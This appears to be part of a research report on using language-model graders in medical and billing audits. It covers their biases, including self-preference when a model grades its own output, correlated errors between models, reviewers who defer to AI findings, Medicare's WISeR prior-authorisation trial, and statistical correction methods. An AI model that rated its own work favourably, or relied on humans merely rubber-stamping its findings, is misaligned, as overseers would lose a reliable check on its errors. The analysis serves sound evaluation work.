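A new prompt or model can make an audit stricter or more lenient without making it more accurate. That is a problem because errors in one direction do more damage in an audit than the same number split between both directions.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 charts contain a violation. One grader misses 25 of them and wrongly fails 25 compliant charts, while another passes every chart. Both would agree with a perfect human reviewer on 95% of charts, but the first reports the correct violation rate of 5% and the second reports zero. Auditing 100,000 charts would make the first grader's rate more precise but would not correct the second's. An insurer that projected these rates onto all of a provider's claims would ask for roughly the right total if it used the first grader and nothing if it used the second.

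Half of the charts the first grader fails are compliant, so its results still don't justify demanding money on individual claims. Random errors also don't necessarily cancel out. A grader with a 5% chance of error on every chart would miss two or three violations but wrongly fail about 48 compliant charts, and would report a violation rate of 9.5%.

### Leniency and the habit of answering yes

Model graders can accept too much bad work. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Consensus*, using feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback and then judged all of it, including their own. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

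A grader with those two rates would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 92.5% for one that accepted everything.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%), but it also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). It was stricter than a grader that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback, but no better at telling the two kinds apart. d′, which measures that ability, is about 1.1 for both graders.

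Majority voting made the graders' estimates more accurate but missed most of the invalid feedback. The worst single grader was off by 17.6 percentage points when estimating how much of a model's feedback was valid. With a majority vote, the largest error was 14.8 points, and it fell to 4.8 after the researchers recovered most of the missing judgements. But the majority caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most of the models accepted most of it. When Jain and colleagues let any four models veto an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

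Newer models may do better, and judging advice about code differs from auditing a chart. Models also aren't always lenient, since all 11 in *CareTransition-Audit* reported more missing information than the clinician did.

How researchers ask for an answer can also affect how often a model says yes. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether research papers on keyhole spine surgery should routinely report each of 166 items. A panel of 77 surgeons had already voted on these items and reached agreement on 59% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one of the two most favourable answers for 81% of the items, Gemini 3 Pro for 87% and GPT-5.2 for 96%.

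All three models endorsed 31 items that fewer than half of the surgeons supported, such as the use of forceps and graspers (30%). The study used different thresholds for the reverse case and found only one item that at least 85% of the surgeons supported and at least one model did not.

The models' answers did rank the items by importance in roughly the same order as the surgeons' votes, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.71. Most of the disagreement was about the cutoffs between levels of agreement. The main analysis counted both favourable answers as strong agreement, and weighted kappa was between 0.08 and 0.19. When İyigün and colleagues counted only the most favourable answer as strong agreement and the next one as moderate, kappa rose to between 0.31 and 0.50.

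They also repeated 40 of the items with a prompt that demanded a single digit and told the model not to decline. The share of favourable answers fell by 2.5 percentage points for Claude, 15 for Gemini and 30 for GPT, which left all three between 65% and 73%. Part of the bias therefore came from the original prompt, but the new prompt changed two things at once, and Claude's small drop could be chance.

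These were opinions about what papers should report, not findings about patients. In an audit, a grader with a habit of answering yes would be lenient when asked whether a chart complied and strict when asked whether it broke a rule. A hospital could test for this by asking the grader both questions about the same charts.

### Length and order

Length bias is a grader's tendency to rate longer text higher than its content deserves. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjustment for which model wrote it.

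Longer answers may deserve some of their higher scores, because completeness was one of the grading criteria. But Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which long answers still scored well when paired with unrelated questions. Yang and colleagues tested the effect by adding the same meaningless padding to answers. Their measure of length bias was 0.55 for the weakest model and about 0.13 for much stronger ones.

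A specific rubric may reduce length bias. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study that found no evidence of this bias when each case had its own rubric. The billing grader that checks a list of required facts for each code uses a similar approach. A grader that decides whether a note is "thorough" is probably more prone to length bias.

A position effect occurs when the result depends on where the text appears. When Yang and colleagues swapped two answers, even strong models sometimes changed their verdict. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that all nine models tested favoured the first answer, despite a prompt meant to prevent this. Researchers can randomise the order, which turns the bias into random error. A hospital could also randomise the items on a checklist, but not the notes in a chart, whose order matters.

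Text in a record can also influence a grader for reasons unrelated to compliance. Li, Akhtar and colleagues list deliberate manipulation as one of the risks. Of the 49 healthcare studies they reviewed, 36 did not test their graders for any bias.

### When one model writes the note and a copy audits it

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own output more favourably than it deserves. Ansari and colleagues measured this by comparing the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave that answer. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

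The effect appeared even though the graders did not know who had written the answers, so hiding the writers' names does not prevent it. Showing the names reduced the effect slightly, and removing the rubric made almost no difference.

The models may favour their own style, or they may just apply the same medical criteria when writing and grading. A model that recommends a treatment as a writer would then approve of it as a grader. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgements, so their results can't show whether a model or its seven critics were right. Consistency can still be a problem in an audit, because a model that misread a test result when writing the note may misread it again when checking.

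Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied yes-or-no criteria, which are closer to audit questions. Software could check these criteria, so the correct answers were in little doubt. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass code that failed a test when GPT-5 had written the code as when an unrelated model had. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a few models showed no self-preference.

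GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely made this mistake with other models' code, and its own failures may have been harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared code of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four groups and zero in the easiest. For simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, self-preference was statistically significant for only two of the 12 models. A panel of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

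None of these experiments had a model audit charts it had written. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) comes closer by testing how AI-written notes affect other models that later summarise the record. The AI notes led to longer summaries with a larger share of unsupported claims. Rewording existing notes with AI, without changing their content, had almost no effect. The material a model adds to a record may therefore matter more than its style, at least for summaries.

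Using a different model family for the audit is only a partial safeguard, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

### Errors that models share

Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one statement followed from another, or which of two explanations was more plausible. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of any two graders have an average correlation of ρ, then k graders provide about as much independent information as

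n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

graders whose errors are unrelated. In the first of three datasets ρ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent reviewers. The formula gives about 1.4 to 1.5 independent reviewers for two models and about 1.7 to 1.9 for two people.

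The comparison probably favors people, because the majority of the same human annotators defined the right answer. If most of them misread a sentence in the same way, the study counted their mistake as correct. Colleagues who trained together would also share more errors than strangers do. A second person probably adds more than a second model, but perhaps by less than these figures suggest.

Better models don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

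Some of this correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and each grader independently made mistakes on 5% of items, each grader would appear to be right about 92% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.33. Wrong answers in the key would have to be quite common to explain the whole 0.56.

Adding weaker models to a panel makes its errors more independent but doesn't always make the panel more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent graders, compared with 1.4 for the three strong models, yet its majority vote was right slightly less often (91.5% against 93.3%).

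In an audit, a second model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that a finding is right, as it was for the hardest requests in *SciIntBench*. Disagreement is more useful because at least one model must be wrong, so a person can check those charts first.

### Outcome knowledge, fatigue and pay

Human reviewers are prone to hindsight bias, which makes a bad outcome seem more predictable once they know about it. A reviewer who knows that a patient died of sepsis may treat a vague note as an obvious warning, and fail care that would have passed if the patient had gone home. The bias matters most for judgements about quality and preventable harm, and hardly affects simple checks such as whether a form has a signature.

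A model that reads the whole chart also sees the outcome, so it may have a similar bias. The remedy for both models and human reviewers is to show them only what the doctor knew at the time. Software can cut off the record at a given hour, although a later note may contain the only explanation for an earlier decision.

Tired reviewers are likely to search less thoroughly, and whether they wrongly pass or wrongly fail a case depends on what they miss. In a sepsis audit, a reviewer who misses the reason for a reduced fluid dose will wrongly fail the case, while one who misses the first mention of an infection may time treatment from too late a point and wrongly pass it. A manager can check for fatigue by comparing findings from the beginning and end of each shift, provided the charts are reviewed in random order. Otherwise, a difference might arise because one hospital's charts were all reviewed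 late in the day.

A reviewer's employer and pay can also bias the review. An auditor paid a share of the money recovered earns more by rejecting claims, while a hospital earns more if its own coders choose higher codes. When the University of Utah's billing department changed a code, it almost always raised it, while the independent auditor in Vancouver found codes too low only somewhat more often than too high. This contrast is only suggestive, because the two studies covered different specialties and payment systems, and the Utah clinicians may really have been coding too low.

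Replacing the reviewer with a model doesn't remove these incentives, because someone still has to choose the prompt and the threshold. A hospital that investigates only the errors that cost it money will gradually build a grader that errs in the hospital's favour, even if nobody intends to cheat.

### Reviewers who see the model's finding first

Many systems ask a person to approve the model's finding. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how a model's suggestions affect people's decisions. In the study, 410 paid annotators labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions, some with suggested labels and others without help. Five people labelled each quotation, and the majority decided its labels.

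When annotators saw no suggestions, a majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested, compared with 81% to 87% when they saw them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. With suggestions, they felt more confident but worked no faster.

The suggestions also made the model look much more accurate. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when judged against people who had worked alone and 0.79 when judged against people who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were the same. Some suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had overlooked, but Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key to check this. The annotators were not experts, and the task was deliberately ambiguous.

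Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups were right on about 80% of the images. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right on 19.8%, the moderately experienced on 24.8% and the most experienced on 45.5%.

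Training may not be enough to stop people from following wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

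If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the drop on the affected ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the advice, so the drop was probably larger among doctors who read it. The trial had no group without advice, so its results don't establish whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped a great deal, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

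These findings matter for audits in which a person only signs off, whatever the law says about who must make the decision. Suppose 50 of 1,000 charts contain a violation, and a model flags 30 of them with no false alarms. A reviewer working alone would catch 80% of the violations, or 40. If the same reviewer sees the model's findings first and notices only a quarter of the violations it missed, close to the rate for the moderately experienced radiologists, the two together catch 35, five fewer than the reviewer alone. If the reviewer instead read the charts first and the hospital then combined both sets of findings, they would catch about 46, provided the reviewer was as good at catching the violations the model missed as the others.

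The sign-off would also appear reliable, because the reviewer would have overruled the model on only five charts, an agreement rate of 99.5%. The more the reviewer deferred, the higher this rate would be. Deference may also explain part of the 92% agreement in the San Diego sepsis trial.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes another labelling project that, as a simple precaution, revealed the model's answer only after the annotator had recorded a decision. The model still found several examples that people had overlooked. Working this way takes at least as much human time as an audit without a model, so a hospital might do it only for some charts. For the rest, it could occasionally show reviewers a finding it knows to be wrong, as the experiments did. The share they correct would show how much protection the sign-off provides.

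## Medicare's use of AI review and the rules on who may decide

When companies use AI to help decide what Medicare will pay for, Medicare relies on a person to sign off on the model's findings, but someone who only signs off may miss many of the model's mistakes. Medicare's general rules on who may refuse payment were written for simpler software and depend mainly on whether someone has to read the medical record.

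### What a computer may deny

Medicare's contractors used to divide their work into automated review by computer, routine review by staff without medical training, and complex review by licensed professionals. CMS's *Elimination of Routine Reviews Including Documentation Compliance Reviews* (2017) ended routine review and renamed complex review "medical record review". The table lists the three types of review in CMS's *Chapter 3 Revisions (Segment 1) in Publication (Pub.) 100-08 Program Integrity Manual* (2024), which took effect in January 2025.

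| Type of review | Who decides | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | Software | Electronic information, without a person reading the medical record |
| Non-medical record | A person, without clinical judgement | The claim itself, for instance when the provider has sent no records |
| Medical record | A licensed nurse, therapist or doctor, for questions of coverage | The records behind the claim |

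Software may deny a claim when there is a "clear policy", meaning a statute, regulation or formal coverage decision that specifies when a service is always non-covered, wrongly coded or improperly billed. It may then deny the claim even if no one has opened the records the provider attached. It may also enforce quantity limits and reject claims with obvious typing errors, such as 10,000 blood cultures for one patient in a day.

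Medical necessity is different because it depends on facts about the patient. The manual requires a licensed professional to work out the patient's condition from the records and compare it with the coverage rules. The reviewer cannot use clinical judgement to override a rule, which was the main issue in the disputed equipment audits of 2006 and 2008. The requirements for coding are looser. Recovery auditors, who look for overpayments after Medicare has paid, must use certified coders, but CMS only encourages its regional contractors to use them.

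A language model that reads charts does not fit neatly into any of these types, because it uses the medical record without a human reader. In the manual, CMS encourages its regional contractors to use screening tools or "natural language coding software" at an earlier stage to find suspicious claims, but the contractors may not deny a claim simply because it fails one screening criterion. They can therefore use a model to select charts for a nurse to read, but the nurse has to decide whether the care was necessary.

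### How WISeR divides the work

On 1 January 2026, CMS began a six-year trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) invited technology companies to review requests for services that CMS considered prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. CMS chose services with published coverage rules and preferred some because software could approve them with little manual review.

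The main process is prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks whether Medicare will pay before treating the patient. A mistaken refusal at this stage can delay treatment, whereas a mistaken audit finding mainly affects payment, because the care has already happened. An advance reviewer does have the advantage of not knowing how the treatment turned out. Doctors can also skip the request, treat the patient and submit a claim. The same company then checks the records before Medicare pays, which is much closer to an audit.

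Medicare's regional contractors still process the claims but follow the company's decision, according to *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress.

A clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Approvals do not need this review, and CMS wants to automate them wherever possible.

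Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 200 of them break the coverage rules. The software approves 50 of those 200, and these errors go uncorrected because nobody reviews them. It flags the other 150, along with 80 requests that meet the rules, for a clinician to review. A clinician who corrects three quarters of the false alarms will wrongly refuse 20 requests, while one who corrects only a quarter will wrongly refuse 60. The clinician's review can therefore protect patients only if the clinician is willing to disagree with the software.

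The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, questions whether the clinicians have enough time and authority to overrule the software. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports this criticism alongside CMS's statement that licensed clinicians follow standardised, evidence-based procedures. That statement explains who is responsible for a refusal, but the share of the software's flags that clinicians reject would be better evidence of whether they review the flags properly.

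### What a vendor earns from a refusal

CMS pays its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays the WISeR vendors a percentage of what they save Medicare. To calculate those savings, CMS takes the average payment for similar claims in the region over the previous 12 months for each refused request that never leads to a paid claim, then subtracts the share that the regional contractors would probably have denied anyway. The percentage can be as high as 20%, according to EFF's statement in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*.

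If the average claim is $2,000 and contractors used to deny 3% of such claims, each denial counts as a saving of $1,940. A vendor with a 20% share of the savings earns $388 for a denial and nothing for an approval.

CMS has safeguards against unjustified refusals. A vendor must process unlimited resubmissions at its own expense. It gets paid only once for repeated refusals of the same request within 120 days, and loses that payment if the provider wins an appeal. CMS also audits decisions against Medicare's coverage rules, lowers payments to vendors with poor quality scores, and can remove a vendor that makes too many mistakes.

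*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that EFF obtained by suing CMS, including a guide under which low quality scores reduce vendors' payments by only 5% to 10%. If a vendor has 1,000 refusals that stand and loses 10% of its pay for being too strict, it still earns more overall if the extra strictness produces 112 more refusals that stand. With a 5% reduction, it needs only 53 more. These figures ignore the cost of handling the requests. The threat of removal is probably a stronger deterrent than the quality adjustment, provided vendors believe CMS would carry it out.

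### Refusals and delays in the first three months

EFF reports that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix Health, the vendor for Washington, refused more requests than it approved. EFF thinks these figures support reports of unusually high denial rates.

However, the refusal rate could be high even if few refusals were wrong. CMS chose these services because it suspected that doctors were overusing them, and some of the refused requests may have been missing a document. The count may also include the same request several times, since doctors can resubmit it as often as they like.

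A low refusal rate can be just as uninformative. About a month before the launch, Ohio's vendor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Approvals from that period would not be evidence that doctors in Ohio followed the rules.

Later refusal rates will be hard to compare with the early ones. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* states that providers with an average approval rate of at least 80% would be exempt for a year. The remaining providers will be those with higher refusal rates, so a vendor's overall refusal rate will rise even if its standards stay the same.

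*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces over 800 more pages of records, which EFF released in October. Newsweek's article on the records, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson), covers letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. New Jersey's vendor, Genzeon, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Arizona's vendor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix that it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance.

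Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and technical faults, which it said had not affected the clinical reviews.

Most of this is evidence of bad administration and shows little about whether the software or the clinicians judged requests correctly. Bad administration still matters to patients waiting for treatment. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks. Hanson notes that the letters do not show whether anyone lost necessary care.

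Any CMS audits of the vendors' decisions would be much better evidence of accuracy. EFF requested them, along with tests of the software for accuracy and bias, but wrote in September that little was known about the AI systems.

### Why appeals are a poor measure of error

A high rate of successful appeals does not prove that most denials are wrong, though critics of insurers often treat it as proof. Suppose a vendor denies 1,000 requests, 100 of them wrongly. Doctors appeal 50 denials, mostly ones they expect to overturn, and win 40. The reversal rate is then 80%, even though only 10% of the denials were wrong. If the doctors had been too busy to appeal, there would be no reversal rate to calculate, and the error rate would still be 10%.

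WISeR's rules make this selection especially severe. A doctor can resubmit a refused request, but can appeal only after providing the service, submitting a claim and receiving a denial. If the patient gives up on the procedure, the doctor cannot appeal, and the vendor keeps its payment whether or not the refusal was correct.

Doctors may also add documents on appeal. A reviewer who refuses a spinal injection because the file does not mention earlier treatment may be right on the evidence available. If the doctor then finds the missing note and wins, the reversal shows that the file was incomplete. A failed appeal is weak evidence that the refusal was correct, because the person deciding it may misread the rule in the same way as the vendor.

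CMS proposed counting how often a vendor re-examines a refusal and concludes that it should have approved the request in the first place. This count is more useful because it separates admitted mistakes from refusals reversed for other reasons, although a vendor that earns money from refusals has little reason to admit mistakes. EFF's September account gives no figures for reversals of any kind.

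### Audits of the diagnoses insurers report

In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to cover Medicare patients, and it pays more for sicker ones. Insurers report each patient's diagnoses, and risk adjustment audits check whether medical records support them. An insurer is paid too much if it reports a diagnosis the patient does not have, and too little if it misses one.

In May 2025, CMS announced that it would audit all of the roughly 550 eligible plans each year instead of about 60. It planned to increase its team of medical coders from 40 to about 2,000 and to use software that flags unsupported diagnoses for the coders to verify. The coders' check protects insurers from the software's false alarms. But if the coders read only the flagged diagnoses, they will not find the unsupported ones that the software missed. It may also be hard to keep so many new coders consistent,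 since larger teams agreed less than small ones in the reviews of patient harm.

On 16 November 2026, CMS proposed further changes to these audits as part of a broader rule. It estimates that they could recover an average of about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). If stricter coders increased that amount by 1%, insurers would owe about another $90 million a year. The public can comment on the proposal until 19 January 2027.

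Medicare's manual requires contractors to test how well their reviewers agree and to report the results, but the passage that requires this sets no minimum level of agreement. Federal rules do set a minimum for similar audits in the health insurance marketplaces, where people buy their own coverage. Under 45 CFR 153.630, an insurer's outside auditor must achieve at least 95% consistency among its reviewers (85% was enough for the 2015 and 2016 coverage years). HHS decides how to measure consistency.

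If consistency means simple percent agreement, 95% is a weaker standard than it sounds. Suppose two coders each reject 5% of diagnoses and agree on 95% of them. Of every 1,000 diagnoses, both reject 25, and each rejects another 25 that the other accepts. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.47. That is close to the 0.48 for AdvanceMed and SafeGuard, which agreed on 85% of Medicare claims.

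The standard would be even less informative for a model, because repeated runs share any systematic misreading of the rules. Agreement among an auditor's own staff has some of the same weakness.

### Who is responsible for an AI-assisted claim

Hospitals and doctors also use AI to prepare the claims that auditors later check. HCC Buddy's *GAO* (2026) summarises a short note on these tools that the Government Accountability Office published in July 2026. Tools that suggest codes for a human coder to review are already widely used, and newer ones may assign codes on their own. The office found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy. It cites one developer's figure of more than 95%, but that comes from the developer's own report on one five-hospital health system.

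According to the note, such tools could raise spending if they record more diagnoses and services than people would. Some of the extra codes may be correct ones that a busy coder would have missed. HCC Buddy suggests having a coder code a sample of charts without seeing the tool's codes. The tool's extra codes can then be sorted into those the record supports, those that require asking the doctor, and those with no support. Coders should also check which codes the tool missed.

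Providers remain responsible for their claims when they use AI. The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to the government, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A hospital that never checked its coding software, or kept using it after finding that it added unsupported codes, could have trouble defending itself. Medicare's manual also requires a doctor who uses AI to transcribe a visit to sign the note, affirming that it adequately documents the care.

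Some states have also restricted insurers' use of AI. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, allows insurers to use AI but lets only doctors or other qualified health professionals issue denials based on medical necessity. Texas's stricter SB 815, passed in 2025, bars reviewers from using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part. Neither law governs traditional Medicare, so WISeR can use software to help review requests in Texas.

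### The case for wider automated review, and the case against

The best argument for wider automated review is that people check so few claims. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that fewer than 1% of Medicare claims underwent manual review, so for most claims the alternative to a model is no review. With automated approval, doctors could also learn within minutes that Medicare will pay, which would be useful even if people still handled every refusal.

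CMS also points to its earlier prior authorisation programmes. Medicare spent $51 million on five types of outpatient procedure, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, in the last six months of 2019, and $35 million in the same months of 2023. An evaluation of prior authorisation for regular ambulance trips found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. Medicare's regional contractors ran those programmes, so the results support prior authorisation more than AI. The drop in spending also does not show how many of the avoided procedures were unnecessary.

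The main argument against wider review is that it multiplies mistakes as well as correct findings. Suppose 5% of a million claims are improper, and a reviewer catches 80% of those but wrongly denies 5% of the proper ones. Reviewing a random 1% of the claims would catch 400 improper ones and wrongly deny 475. A model with the same accuracy that reviewed all of them would catch 40,000 and wrongly deny 47,500. Medicare would recover far more money, but patients and doctors would face a hundred times as many wrong denials, and many would not contest them.

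The harm would also depend on the service. WISeR excludes emergencies and services that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed. But EFF found a June 2025 planning document that listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions in later years. A backlog of several weeks would be much more dangerous for cancer treatment than for most of the current services.

Congress may end the trial before CMS can expand it. In June 2026, the House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funding for WISeR, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. A temporary spending law that expires on 11 December has kept the programme running.

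Many objections to WISeR concern how the vendors are paid, which CMS could change while keeping the technology. If CMS paid vendors for the cost of each review, as it pays its regional contractors, they would no longer earn more by refusing a request than by approving it.

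## Combining model grades with a sample of human reviews

Under one proposal, a model grades every claim in a batch, experts review a random subset, and the auditor estimates what the experts would have found if they had reviewed every claim. The auditor uses the model's grades only to make that estimate more precise, not to make the final decision on any claim.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) contrasts this with the usual practice, in which researchers compare a model with experts on a convenient set of records, decide that the agreement is high enough, and then discard the experts' findings and rely on the model alone.

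### How the two-stage design works

In the first stage, the model grades all N records. In the second, experts review some of them, chosen at random. The estimated rate of non-compliance is

rate = (1/N) × [sum of all predictions + sum over reviewed records of (human finding − prediction) / π]

A human finding is 1 for a non-compliant record and 0 for a compliant one. The prediction is the model's finding, or a probability based on it, and π is the record's chance of selection for review.

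Suppose a model flags 1,200 of 10,000 claims, and experts review 300 of the 10,000 chosen at random, so each reviewed claim represents about 33. The experts clear 14 claims that the model flagged and fail six that it passed. The model therefore flagged a net eight too many in the sample, or about 267 too many in the batch, which gives a corrected estimate of about 933 bad claims (9.3%).

Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. Auditors set the selection probabilities themselves, so a poor model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Auditors lose this protection if reviewers skip some of the selected records, for example because the files are hard to obtain.

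The number of human reviews depends mainly on how well the model predicts the human findings. Kim measures this with R², the squared correlation between predictions and findings. If n* is the number of reviews that would give the desired precision without a model, the number needed with one is

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²)]

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.70. The auditor needs 65 human reviews with 2,000 model grades, or 93 with only 400. Additional model grades help less and less, because the number of human reviews, n, can never fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. If R² is zero, the model saves no human work.

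A model's accuracy can overstate how much human review it saves. The invented model above is right on about 94% of claims, but because violations are uncommon, its R² is only 0.45. It would reduce the number of human reviews needed from 300 to 167.

Auditors can also review more records of the kinds the model predicts badly. Kim imagines two groups of 500 records, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The design that needs the fewest reviews samples 33 records from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Kim compares this with a design that needs 195 reviews, but that design puts most of them in the first group, where the model is already reliable. Sampling both groups equally would take about 101 reviews, so the realistic reduction is around 7%.

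R² has to be estimated from a pilot study, and the estimate may be too high. If the auditor plans for 0.70 and the true value is 0.40, those 65 reviews give the precision of about 106 ordinary reviews instead of the planned 200. The design also treats the human finding as correct, so its estimate would reflect AdvanceMed's reading of the rules or Palmetto's, depending on who did the reviews.

### Correcting the rate for the grader's mistakes

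Another way to reach 9.3% starts from the grader's error rates. Suppose human review puts the model's sensitivity at 0.80 and its specificity at 0.95. The model flags 80% of the bad claims and 5% of the sound ones, and together these make up the 12% it flagged. Solving for the true rate gives

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s. The paper also shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. This grader overstates rates below 20% and understates rates above 20%.

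The corrected rate may be right while many of the findings behind it are wrong:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad claims | 747 | 187 | 933 |
| Sound claims | 453 | 8,613 | 9,067 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

About 38% of the claims the model flags are sound, and it misses 187 bad ones. Its grades may be accurate enough to estimate a rate, but not to decide individual claims.

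If experts reviewed only the flagged claims, they would confirm 747 as bad and report a rate of 7.5%, which leaves out the bad claims that weren't flagged. To estimate how many were missed, they also have to sample the unflagged claims, but only about one in 47 of those is bad. A sample of 206 would contain about four bad claims, and finding four would be consistent with anywhere from about 50 to 430 missed claims in the whole batch.

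The estimate is also very sensitive to specificity. If the true specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 6.8%. At 0.88, it would be zero, because false alarms would account for all the flags.

Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty about the grader in the confidence interval. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/N + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

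Here f is the share flagged, r is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and bad claims the experts have reviewed. A random sample of 300 claims would contain about 272 sound ones and 28 bad ones. About 70% of the uncertainty would come from specificity, 24% from sensitivity and only 5% from the number of claims the model graded, so having the model grade a million claims would hardly help.

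The next table compares four ways to use 300 expert reviews in this audit. The margins are approximate and leave out a small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues add.

| Use of the 300 reviews | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Ignore the model and report the experts' rate | ±3.3 points |
| Measure sensitivity and specificity, then correct the 12% | ±3.7 points |
| Two-stage estimate, claims chosen at random | ±2.5 points |
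| Two-stage estimate, 94 flagged and 206 unflagged claims | ±2.1 points |

Surprisingly, correcting the model's rate is less precise than ignoring the model. The correction uses the experts' findings only to learn about the grader, and discards what they show directly about the violation rate. The two-stage estimate uses both. (Its margins assume that the auditor first converts the model's findings into probabilities, about 62% for a flagged claim and 2% for an unflagged one.)

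### Error rates borrowed from another audit

The correction is more attractive if someone has already measured the grader's error rates on a large set of claims. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the new batch has a different violation rate, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Those rates might change if another hospital writes its notes differently.

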